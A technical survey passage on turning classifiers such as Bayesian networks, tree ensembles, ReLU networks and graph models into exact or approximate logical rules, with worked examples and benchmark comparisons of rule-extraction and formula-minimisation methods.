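Shih and colleagues convert Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams. These classifiers calculate the probability of a class and output "yes" if it reaches a threshold. The algorithm branches on the value of each feature in a fixed order. Each branch leaves a smaller classifier that depends only on the remaining features. If two branches leave classifiers that give the same output for every input, the algorithm merges them, which turns the tree into a diagram.

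The loan model's decision tree, for example, tests for a guarantor and collateral in two places, once for applicants without steady income and once for those with steady income but high debt. Merging the two branches reduces the number of tests from six to four.

The order in which a diagram tests features can greatly affect its size. Suppose a bank has ten separate routes to approval, each with two conditions. A diagram that tests the two conditions of each route together has 20 nodes. If it tests the first condition of every route before any of the second conditions, it has 2,046 nodes, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of first conditions.

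In a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier, each feature raises or lowers the odds of the class independently of the others. After i yes/no features, the diagram has at most 2^i branches. The classifiers left at this level differ only in how strong a combination of the other n − i features must be for a "yes". Those features have only 2^(n−i) combinations, so at most about that many of the classifiers are distinct. At every level, the smaller of these two limits is about 2^(n/2) or less, so the size of the diagram grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). For 20 features, 2^(n/2) is about a thousand, while 2^n is about a million. Shih and colleagues prove that converting the classifier into a diagram is still NP-hard.

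A program can extract prime implicants from the diagram by working down from the top feature. For the loan model, it first looks for terms that guarantee approval whether or not the applicant has steady income. The only one is "guarantor and collateral". It then looks for terms that guarantee approval for applicants with steady income, and finds "low debt" and "guarantor and collateral". The second is already on the list, so the program adds steady income only to the first, which gives "steady income and low debt".

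One classifier that Shih and colleagues converted predicts a US House member's party from 16 votes. Its diagram has 630 nodes for 65,536 possible voting records, which a program can handle easily, but the rules are harder to manage. Shih and colleagues count 506 prime-implicant explanations, each with 9 to 13 votes. Even if none of them overlapped, they would cover fewer than half of the possible records, so a DNF that is exact for every record needs other terms.

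*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a much faster algorithm for the conversion. The algorithm arranges the features in a tree instead of a single sequence, and stops following a branch once the values so far settle the decision. It finished 492 of 554 test problems within a limit of four hours each, compared with 166 for the best earlier program. On four hard problems with 22 yes/no features (about 4.2 million possible inputs), the results had between 5 and 2,894 nodes, fewer than the earlier program's diagrams.

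The output is a nested formula in which "and" and "or" can alternate, rather than a list of rules. Parts joined by "or" never share a feature, so a program can quickly derive the explanation of any single decision.

The new algorithm also works for more than two classes. Zhang and Darwiche demonstrate this on a classifier with only 18 possible inputs, which assigns one of three disease types. It assigns type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. A program can use the formula for "not type 0" to work out what would change the diagnosis to type 0, such as a low heart rate together with blood pressure that isn't high. All 554 test problems have two classes because the earlier program can't handle more, so they don't measure the new algorithm's speed with more classes.

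### One tree for a whole forest

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal and Schiffer replace a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, with the smallest single tree that gives the same class on every input. Finding this tree is NP-hard. The thresholds in the ensemble divide the feature space into boxes within which its output never changes. Their algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the smallest tree for small groups of boxes, then reuses those results for larger groups until it covers the whole space.

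A single tree equivalent to the ensemble always exists. It can be built by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then determines the output of every tree in the ensemble. The depth of the result is the sum of the depths of the original trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that for some ensembles, no shallower tree is equivalent.

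Suppose 21 trees each test a different yes/no feature and take a majority vote. The ensemble has only 21 tests, but a DNF for either class needs 352,716 terms. An equivalent single tree needs at least one leaf for each term in both DNFs, and the smallest such tree has exactly that many, 705,432.

*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* also notes that born-again trees contain many "inexpressive regions" that don't help classify the samples. An exact tree must match the ensemble over the whole feature space, including these regions.

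### A neural network as a decision tree

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree. Once we know which units are on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The tree therefore tests whether each unit is on, one after another, and each leaf contains the formula for one on/off combination.

The small network used to illustrate bound propagation has two hidden units, which receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The first is always on for the allowed inputs. The second is on when x₁ is greater than x₂. Class 1 then scores 2x₁ and class 2 scores 2x₂, so class 1 wins. If the second unit is off, the two scores are equal. The equivalent tree therefore has a single test, "x₁ is greater than x₂".

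This test compares two features, so it is not a single-feature literal. In a larger network, a single test can involve a weighted sum of all the inputs. Someone reading a rule made of such tests still has to do much of the network's arithmetic.

The tree can also be very large. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes a related type of network in which M units represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 20 units represent about a million. The network is compact because many branches share the same weights.

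In an ordinary ReLU network, many combinations of on and off units may be impossible. If a network has two inputs and a single layer of 20 units, the units correspond to 20 straight lines that divide the plane into at most 211 regions. But the number of regions can grow very quickly with more inputs and layers.

### Networks designed to be read as rules

Some researchers design networks that correspond to formulas from the start. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one layer of units that act roughly like "and" and another layer of units that act roughly like "or". After training, a program rounds the weights to turn each unit into a rule, but the rules often perform worse than the network, partly because one unit can encode several rules. In one example, rounding gives a single rule with five conditions, although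 three rules of four conditions each together describe the unit exactly. Baugh and colleagues therefore split such units before rounding. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains networks until their weights become whole numbers, so that suitable units match operations in a logic where statements can be partly true. In tests on six datasets, Leandro found only one formula that needed no approximation. It used two features and was 97.2% accurate on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark. Both methods produce new models, so they don't explain a network that is already trained.

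### TREPAN, DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Researchers have extracted approximate rules from neural networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found a surge of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for the units inside the network and then combine them.

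TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, is a pedagogical method that trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because fewer training examples reach each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs for a branch and querying the network for their classes. Its tests can also have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so it can state the majority rule in one line.

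DeepRED (2016) is decompositional and works backwards through the layers. It first learns rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. It then replaces each condition on a hidden unit with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until only input features remain. This can produce a huge number of rules. For example, if a rule has three conditions and DeepRED replaces each with four rules, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the next layer multiplies them again.

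*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids this multiplication. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's class from the values of that layer's units. It then learns, directly from the input features, when the whole "if" part of each rule is true. If this takes four rules, the total is four instead of 64.

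Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a variant of DeepRED that uses a newer tree learner. They didn't test TREPAN, but they included a simpler pedagogical method, which trains an ordinary tree on the network's outputs without generating new inputs. The table gives the average fidelity on held-out data and the average number of rules.

| Task | Ordinary tree | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
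|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Breast tumour type | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

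ECLAIRE has higher fidelity than the DeepRED variant on every task, though by only 0.1 percentage points on tumour types. On the two cancer tasks and the two physics tasks, it gains at most 2 percentage points over the ordinary tree and uses two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, the ordinary tree does better with fewer than half as many rules.

The exception is XOR, a task where each input has ten numbers between 0 and 1 and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Neither number is informative by itself, so an ordinary tree finds no useful first test. The network has learned to combine them, and ECLAIRE can use this because it starts from the hidden layers. However, ECLAIRE needed 87 rules to reach 91.4% fidelity, while four rules, two for each class, would describe the intended function exactly.

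ECLAIRE's rules also vote on each input, so a rule can apply to an input even when the rule set as a whole gives a different class from the one the rule predicts. This can't happen in a DNF with a default class.

### CFIRE: combining local explanations

*CFIRE* combines many local explanations into one DNF for each class. It works with any method that scores how important each feature was for a decision, such as LIME or SHAP. Each literal restricts a feature to an interval, so a term describes a box in the feature space. For each class, the method has four steps:

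1. Take the sampled inputs to which the network gives this class, and find the important features for each one. A feature counts as important if it has more than 1% of the total score.
2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs.
3. For each set, build the smallest box that contains the inputs for which those features were important. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
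4. Choose boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered, and join them with "or".

The second step could produce far too many sets, since every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. *CFIRE* therefore keeps a set only if adding any other feature would make it less frequent. If features b, d and e are never important together unless a is too, the method drops {b, d, e} and keeps {a, b, d, e}. In a small example in the paper, this reduces 19 sets to 7 without losing information.

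The last step may not choose the optimal set of boxes. Finding the DNF with the fewest terms that fits a sample is NP-hard, even when the question is only whether two terms are enough.

*CFIRE* tests the method on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. The networks for each dataset are about equally accurate but may reach their decisions differently, so a good result on one could be luck. For each network, the method tries three local explainers (LIME, a version of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients) and keeps the rule set that best matches the network on the sample.

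The main baseline joins rules from Anchors in the same greedy way. One version may use only as many terms as CFIRE, and another has no limit. The table reports average F1 scores on held-out data, measured against the network's outputs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when rules give the wrong class or leave inputs uncovered.

| Dataset | Features | CFIRE | Anchors, same size | Anchors, no limit |
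|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.93, 4.4 terms | 0.71 | 0.90, 5.6 terms |
| Home equity credit | 23 | 0.86, 14.0 | 0.56 | 0.89, 68.5 |
| Spam | 57 | 0.87, 9.2 | 0.45 | 0.76, 21.7 |
| Dry beans, 7 classes | 16 | 0.91, 34.5 | 0.80 | 0.87, 64.0 |
| Wine, 3 classes | 13 | 0.66, 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.87, 10.4 |
| Vehicles, 4 classes | 18 | 0.55, 19.5 | 0.57 | 0.61, 36.6 |

CFIRE had a higher F1 score than the same-size version of Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets. The unlimited version of Anchors did better than CFIRE on eight datasets and worse on five, but it usually needed many more terms. CFIRE is therefore most useful when a short rule set matters more than the highest agreement. It is also faster; on the spam data, it took about three minutes per network, while Anchors took more than two hours.

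CFIRE failed on 13 of the 700 networks, meaning it gave no rule for some class or did no better than chance. The same-size version of Anchors failed on 564 and the unlimited version on 65. A third method, CEGA, works only for two classes and uses at most three features per term by default. Its average F1 score was 0.57 or lower on all seven two-class datasets, which *CFIRE* attributes to boxes that are too general.

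The boxes don't extend beyond the sampled inputs, so some new inputs fall outside all of them. On the wine data, the rules were right for 85% of the inputs they covered, but the gaps lowered the F1 score to 0.66. Boxes for different classes can also overlap. One network for the blood donation data got these two rules:

- class 0 if the amount is between 250 and 4,250;
- class 1 if the recency is between 1 and 4 and the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500.

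A person with a recency of 3 and an amount of 2,000 fits both rules. *CFIRE* resolves such conflicts by choosing the class whose matching term was more accurate, so neither rule is a sufficient condition for its class. These rules came from LIME. For the same network, Integrated Gradients led to rules that use recency for class 0 instead of class 1, with almost identical F1 scores (0.899 and 0.895). An auditor who saw only one of these rule sets could misunderstand how the network uses recency, and fidelity scores don't reveal this problem.

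### AXSGC: starting from abductive explanations

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) presents AXSGC, a method for explaining a model that classifies the nodes of a graph. AXSGC starts from abductive explanations (AXps) rather than from LIME or SHAP, which give no guarantee about the features they select. In three of the paper's four datasets, each node is a document, the links are citations, and the features record which words a document contains.

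The model is a Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). It mixes each document's features with those of its neighbours twice, then applies a linear classifier. A document's class therefore depends on its own words and those of documents up to two links away. An AXp is a set of pairs, each containing a document and a word in it.

The score is linear, so the deletion algorithm needs no solver. Suppose four pairs contribute 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival. If the explanation fixes only the first pair, the worst case is that the second and third disappear and the fourth stays. The lead is then 4 − 3 = 1, so the first pair alone guarantees the class. With several rivals, the lead over each must stay positive in the worst case.

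This guarantee covers fewer changes than the standard definition does. The calculation allows words outside the explanation to be removed but never adds new ones, so a new word in a neighbouring document could still change the class.

The explanations are also long. They average 67 pairs on Cora, a citation dataset with 2,708 documents, and 629 on the larger PubMed dataset, where the longest has 45,288 pairs.

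An AXp refers to particular documents, so it can't serve as a rule for other nodes. AXSGC replaces each word-document pair with a more general fact, such as "the word 'gene' is in this node's AXp because of some document two links away". It then trains a decision tree, at most 12 tests deep, to predict the SGC's class from these facts. The paths to each class give a DNF for that class.

Cavalcante and Rocha compared AXSGC with LogicXGNN, another method that extracts rules with a decision tree, with the same maximum tree depth for both. The table shows fidelity on test nodes, the number of rules, and the average number of conditions per rule.

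| Dataset | AXSGC | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100%, 6 rules, 2.5 conditions | 100%, 4 rules, 1.8 conditions |
| Cora | 90.7%, 77, 8.1 | 78.6%, 318, 9.4 |
| Citeseer | 83.5%, 72, 9.5 | 76.6%, 445, 9.6 |
| PubMed | 99.9%, 31, 4.2 | 69.7%, 153, 7.6 |

On Cora, the ten AXSGC rules with the widest coverage apply to 80% of the nodes, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN.

The comparison probably favours AXSGC, because LogicXGNN was designed and tested mainly for classifying whole graphs. The PubMed set-up may also have made that task unusually easy, since the SGC itself was 99.9% accurate there, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer.

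### How a learned tree loses the guarantee

Joining complete AXps with "or" preserves their guarantee, but a learned tree doesn't keep the AXps complete because it selects only the conditions required to separate its training examples.

Suppose the bank's records include no applicant with both steady income and high debt. One AXp for approval is "steady income and low debt", but a tree trained on these records can leave out the debt condition. The resulting rule, "if steady income, then approve", has perfect fidelity on the records but is wrong for applicant (1,0,1,0). The AXSGC rules for Cora leave out far more. They have about eight conditions each, while the AXps they are derived from average 67 pairs.

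AXSGC also loses information when it makes the pairs more general. A word's effect on the score depends on how strongly its document is connected to the node. The general fact records only that some document at a certain distance contributed the word, so two nodes with the same facts can have different scores and classes.

The AXSGC rules are also hard to use without the model, because their conditions refer to a node's AXp as well as its words. Computing the AXp requires the model's weights and the class the model has chosen. In the loan model, steady income appears in an AXp only if the model approves the applicant, so the condition "steady income is in the AXp" guarantees approval, even though some applicants with steady income are rejected. The facts given to the tree in AXSGC can reveal the class in a similar way, which probably raises the tree's fidelity.

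Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that their global rules are not guaranteed to be sufficient. To restore the guarantee, a program would have to search for counterexamples to each finished rule and add conditions until none remained. The rules would probably become longer, as Anchors' rules did when Ignatiev and colleagues repaired them.

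## How are rules shortened, and what does shortening cost?

A DNF can often be shortened without changing its output for any input. Once no such shortening is possible, any shorter DNF must differ from the model on at least one input.

### The Quine-McCluskey algorithm

In the 1950s, Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed an algorithm that finds a DNF with the fewest possible terms. It starts with one full-length term for each "yes" row of the truth table. It then merges any two terms that differ in the value of only one feature, because the class is the same either way. For example, *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) simplifies "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

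The loan model has seven approved rows, so the algorithm starts with seven terms and 28 literals. In the table, x marks a feature that merging has removed from a term.

| Stage | Terms (a,b,c,d) | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0011, 1100, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 28 |
| First round | 0x11, x011, 110x, 11x0, x111, 1x11, 11x1, 111x | 24 |
| Second round | xx11, 11xx | 4 |

A term can take part in several merges, so the first round produces eight terms from seven. Merging stops when only the prime implicants "guarantor and collateral" and "steady income and low debt" remain, because they differ in more than one feature.

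The algorithm then chooses the fewest prime implicants that cover every "yes" row. For the loan model it must keep both, since only "steady income and low debt" covers 1100 and only "guarantor and collateral" covers 0011. Every monotone model needs all of its prime implicants, because an applicant with only the advantages in one prime implicant satisfies no other.

For other models the choice matters. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" unless a, b and c are all true or all false. It has six "yes" rows and six prime implicants, each covering two rows. Three are enough:

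(a and not b) or (b and not c) or (c and not a).

But the following formula is also exact, and none of its four terms can go without leaving a row uncovered:

(a and not b) or (not a and b) or (b and not c) or (not b and c).

### Why the smallest DNF is hard to find

A truth table for 30 features has more than a billion rows, and a function can have more prime implicants than its table has rows. Finding the fewest terms that cover every row is NP-hard even with the full table.

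The problem is harder still when the starting point is a formula instead of a table. It then means deciding whether a shorter formula exists that agrees with the original on every input. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that this is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that also contains the search for a smallest abductive explanation (AXp).

### Espresso

Espresso, a program that researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley developed in the early 1980s to simplify circuits, gives up the guarantee of a smallest formula. It starts from any DNF and doesn't list all the rows or prime implicants. It repeats three steps until the formula stops getting shorter:

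1. **Expand:** drop literals from each term as long as the term covers no "no" input.
2. **Remove:** delete terms whose inputs the other terms already cover.
3. **Reduce:** add literals to a term so that it covers only what the others miss, which lets it expand in a different direction next time.

The third step can shorten the four-term formula above. The term "a and not b" covers the rows 100 and 101, but "not b and c" also covers 101, so Espresso can reduce "a and not b" to "a and not b and not c", then expand it to "a and not c". The new term also covers 110, which makes "b and not c" unnecessary and leaves three terms. In larger problems, Espresso can still stop at a formula that isn't the shortest.

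Neither method can make parity or majority short, because those functions have no short exact DNF.

### Unnecessary literals in decision trees

A decision tree provides an exact DNF, but its paths often contain unnecessary literals. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains, even in the smallest possible tree.

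Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least one of ten advantages. A decision tree must test all ten before refusing an applicant, so it has a path where the first nine tests fail and the tenth succeeds. That path has ten literals, but the last one alone guarantees approval.

Izza and colleagues also found redundancy in trees from textbooks and in trees built by programs that search for optimal ones. In the tic-tac-toe path described earlier, for example, three of the five literals are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundancy.

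Removing the extra literals from a tree's paths takes little computation because the deletion algorithm needs no solver. The algorithm can also keep the tree's own conditions, such as "age under 40", instead of one person's exact age, so the shortened rule still applies to everyone who follows the path. Joining the shortened paths with "or" gives an exact DNF, since each one still guarantees its class and covers every input it covered before. In the loan tree, the three "yes" paths become "a and b", "c and d" and "c and d". Shortening the paths and deleting the duplicate reduces the formula from nine literals to four without a truth table.

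Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, compared path length with the size of the smallest AXp on seven datasets, using up to 500 inputs from each. On the adult income data, the average path had 10.7 tests and the average smallest AXp had 6.8 features. The averages were 11.8 and 8.2 on letter recognition, but only 6.6 and 6.2 on a dataset of textures. Some of the reduction may come from paths that test the same numerical feature more than once, since each feature counts only once in an AXp.

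### Inflated explanations

An AXp fixes each of its features at a single value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens these values into sets or ranges. In an inflated explanation, every combination of the allowed values guarantees the class, and adding any other value to one of the sets would break the guarantee.

One of their examples is a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. It predicts a risk for young and senior drivers whose cars are red, blue, green or black, and no risk for anyone else. For a young driver with a red car, the AXp gives the rule "young and red", which covers only one of the 18 possible inputs. The algorithm tries to add each other value in turn:

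- It adds "senior", because a senior driver with a red car is also a risk, but not "adult".
- It adds blue, green and black, but not silver or white.

The inflated rule covers all eight risky inputs. Written with exact values, the same DNF would need eight terms.

For numerical features, the algorithm moves the upper and lower limits in small steps. Another example calculates a student's score as the larger of the research project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks range from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. If a student has 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project, those two marks guarantee a B. With steps of 0.2, the algorithm widens the quiz range to 0–6.6 and the project range to 7–8.8. With a quiz mark of 6.8, full marks on the exam and homework would bring the score to 9.04, an A.

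The result can depend on which feature the algorithm widens first. Suppose x and y can each range from 0 to 10, the model outputs yes when x + y is at most 10, and both features are 3 in the input being explained. If the algorithm widens x first, x can range from 0 to 7, but then y can't go above 3. If it widens y first, the ranges swap.

Izza and colleagues tested inflation on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. A tree compares each feature with only a few thresholds, so the algorithm can add whole intervals at a time. Each explanation took about 7 seconds on average. Most datasets took much less, but one breast cancer dataset averaged 144 seconds, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary AXp. Inflation had no benefit on three datasets with only yes/no features, because allowing both values of such a feature is the same as removing it.

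### Don't-care inputs

Quine-McCluskey can produce a shorter formula if some rows are "don't-cares", meaning the formula may assign them either class. The algorithm includes these rows when it merges terms, but the final formula doesn't have to cover them.

The bank records from the learned-tree example, which include no applicant with both steady income and high debt, lack four rows of the truth table. If the algorithm treats these rows as don't-cares, it can shorten the loan formula to

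a or (c and d).

This formula has three literals instead of four and matches every record. But like the learned tree's rule, it wrongly approves (1,0,1,0), as well as (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,1). The shorter formula would be as reliable as the original if the missing combinations were impossible, but when they are only unobserved, its outputs for them are guesses.

*TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) uses don't-cares to simplify a new kind of classifier. Each node in the classifier selects a few yes/no inputs, adds up their weights, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. A node with six inputs has only 64 input combinations, so a program can list them all and use Quine-McCluskey to write the node as a DNF. Any combination that doesn't occur in the training data is a don't-care.

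The table shows the average size of a node's formula across 28 datasets.

| Inputs per node | Terms, exact | Literals, exact | Terms, with don't-cares | Literals, with don't-cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 |

For nodes with six inputs, treating input combinations absent from the training data as don't-cares removes almost two thirds of the literals. Soegeng and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, but with don't-cares the formula is guaranteed to match the node only on combinations in the training data. This matters less if the developer replaces the nodes with the formulas, because the formulas are then the model. If the formulas are used to explain a model already in use, any disagreement with it is an error in the explanation.

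The complete classifier adds up weights for the node formulas and for individual features, so it isn't a single DNF either. In a model that classifies irises, the rule "petal length at least 5.76 or petal width at least 1.87" adds 8.85 to the score of one species and subtracts 10.55 from another's, so it doesn't determine the class by itself.

Soegeng and colleagues, who work for a company that sells products based on the method, treat 50 literals as the most that people can understand. They cite experiments by Lage and colleagues, but those found that longer rule sets slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy. On 10 of the 14 two-class datasets, the TT-Sparse models averaged more than 50 literals, and one had 262.

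Leaving out whole terms also shortens a formula. Barbiero and colleagues rank terms by how many samples they apply to, then add them to the formula one by one until its accuracy on separate data stops improving. If few applicants have both a guarantor and collateral, this method could drop "guarantor and collateral" from the loan formula. The formula's approvals would all still be correct, but it would refuse some applicants whom the bank accepts.

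### Probabilistic explanations

A probabilistic explanation keeps fewer features than an AXp and allows some exceptions. A set of features S is sufficient with probability δ for an input v if

P(f(x) = f(v), given that x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ,

where x is usually a random point in the feature space, with every point equally likely. With δ = 1, this is an ordinary weak AXp. The almost-sufficient sets that Blanc, Lange and Tan find by querying a model follow the same idea.

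The refused applicant (1,0,1,0) has the AXp "high debt and no collateral", which guarantees refusal. "No collateral" alone is sufficient with probability 75%, because the model refuses six of the eight possible applicants without collateral. A reader who accepts one exception in four can therefore drop the "high debt" condition.

Like an anchor's precision, the percentage depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If 97% of applicants have low debt and 90% have steady income, and the two are independent, the percentage falls from 75% to about 13%.

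### Why probabilistic explanations are harder to compute

To calculate a probability, a program has to count exceptions, not just find one. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) proves that even checking one proposed set is PP-hard, where PP is a class of problems that involve such counting. For models written as general logical circuits, finding a smallest set is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP contains every problem in Σ₂ᵖ and is probably much harder.

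Finding even an approximately smallest set is hard in general. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites proofs that, for neural networks and decision trees, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size for any α > 0, where d is the number of features. For example, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set at most √d times the smallest size unless P = NP.

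The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee of minimality, because removing a feature can raise or lower the probability of the model's answer. Suppose two features can each be red, green or blue, and the model outputs "yes" if both are red or neither is. For the input (red, red), knowing both features makes "yes" certain, knowing only one gives it a probability of 1/3, and knowing neither gives 5/9. With δ = 0.5, the algorithm can't remove either feature alone, so it keeps both, although the empty set would do.

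Izza and colleagues avoid this problem by instead limiting the share of all inputs that both fit the explanation and get another class. Adding a feature to the explanation never raises this share, so deletion works again. But an explanation can then pass just because it applies to few inputs. With a limit of 20%, "steady income and guarantor" is a minimal explanation for refusing (1,0,1,0). The model approves three of the four applicants who fit it, but those three are only 18.75% of all 16 applicants.

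### Results for decision trees

Counting is easy in a decision tree because every input follows exactly one path. A program multiplies the number of values each path allows for each feature, then adds up the products for each class. With collateral fixed at "no", the loan tree's path "steady income and low debt" allows one value for income, one for debt and two for the guarantor, so it covers two approved applicants. The other "yes" paths require collateral, so they add none.

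In the study of seven datasets, Izza and colleagues used such counts to calculate the smallest explanations at three levels of δ. The table shows the average number of features in these explanations.

| Dataset | Certain | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Adult income | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Textures | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
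| Skin diseases | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Letter recognition | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Allowing 5% exceptions halves the length of explanations for spam but hardly changes it for letters or soybeans. Long explanations shorten the most. Among spam inputs whose AXps had more than seven features, the average length fell from 10.0 features to 5.1 with 5% exceptions and to 3.1 with 10%.

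Finding a smallest set took 0.35 to 18 seconds on average. Simple deletion took about a hundredth of a second, and although it doesn't guarantee a minimal result, at least 96% of its results on every dataset were minimal. Anchors did much worse on the same trees. On the spam data, with uniformly sampled inputs, its rules averaged 28 features and 65% precision.

These percentages treat every combination of features as equally likely, so they may not hold for real emails.

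### Choosing a few features for a whole model

Koriche and Bounia look for a set of at most k features that predicts a black box's decisions as well as possible overall. A set's error is how often two random inputs that agree on its features get different classes, the same measure that Bassan and colleagues use for their relaxed global sets. For the loan model with k = 2, the best sets are {a, b} and {c, d}, each with an error of about 28%.

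A greedy method, which adds the most useful feature at each step, can miss features that are useful only in combination, like the two that matter in the XOR task. Koriche and Bounia therefore use Fourier analysis, which writes the classifier as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Each pattern involves a particular group of features. If the classes are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1, and the error of a set K is

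½ × (1 − the sum of the squared weights of patterns that use only features in K).

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Use queries to search for patterns with large weights, and skip whole families of patterns whose combined weight is small.
2. Discard features that have little influence in the patterns it found.
3. Try every set of up to k remaining features and return the one with the lowest estimated error.

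With high probability, the result's error is within ε of the lowest possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows exponentially with k. The guarantee requires the features to be independent.

In an artificial test, one misleading feature was useful alone, while the others were useful only together. The Fourier method found the right set in all 40 runs. The greedy method chose the misleading feature first and ended with a 25% error in 28 of the 30 runs with k ≥ 3.

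On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the Fourier method had only a small advantage over the greedy method. The Fourier method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's error was never more than 1.8 percentage points above the minimum. On five of the datasets, the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes with k = 5, while the greedy method took less than a second. The experiments set ε to 0.35, which gives a weak guarantee because the error can't exceed 0.5.

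The result is a set of features, which can be turned into rules by assigning the majority class to each combination of their values. For a network trained on the compas data, three yes/no tests had a pairwise error of 13.8%. The error of majority rules is always between half the pairwise error and all of it, so the eight rules based on these tests would disagree with the network on between 6.9% and 13.8% of inputs. Two of the tests are "older than 31" and "younger than 25". The method treats them as independent, so the inputs behind these figures include some that pass both, which no real person can.

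## What can rules refer to when inputs are images or text?

A reader can learn almost nothing from a rule about pixels, even when it matches an image classifier exactly. The explanations that solvers compute for small photographs each include hundreds of pixels, and Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that a pixel is the wrong unit for a human reader. Text has a similar problem, since knowing which token (a word or piece of a word) is in position 17 explains little about a sentence. Blum and colleagues avoided this when they learned Horn rules from language models by building every query from a short list of attributes. Other researchers write rules about named concepts, prototypes taken from training images, or units inside the network.

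### What exactness then depends on

Suppose the bank in the loan example receives photographed documents. A network called the concept detector predicts from the photographs whether each of the four facts holds, and a second stage applies "(a and b) or (c and d)" to those predictions. The formula matches the second stage exactly, but "steady income" now means "the detector found steady income". If the detector recognises steady income and low debt each 95% of the time, with independent errors, an applicant with only those two advantages gets the loan about 90% of the time.

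The formula also has to account for everything the second stage receives. If that includes the photographs as well as the four answers, two applicants with the same answers can get different decisions, and then no formula over the four answers alone can be exact.

Some detectors are themselves rules about a network's neurons. In a worked example from *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), 4,000 of 7,203 test images have a certain visual feature. One rule, which sets upper limits on the values of two neurons, applies to 2,900 of these images and to 31 without the feature. Its precision is 98.94%, but it misses the other 1,100 images with the feature. A second rule applies to those 1,100 and to 221 images without the feature. Joined with "or", the two rules cover every image with the feature, but precision falls to about 94%.

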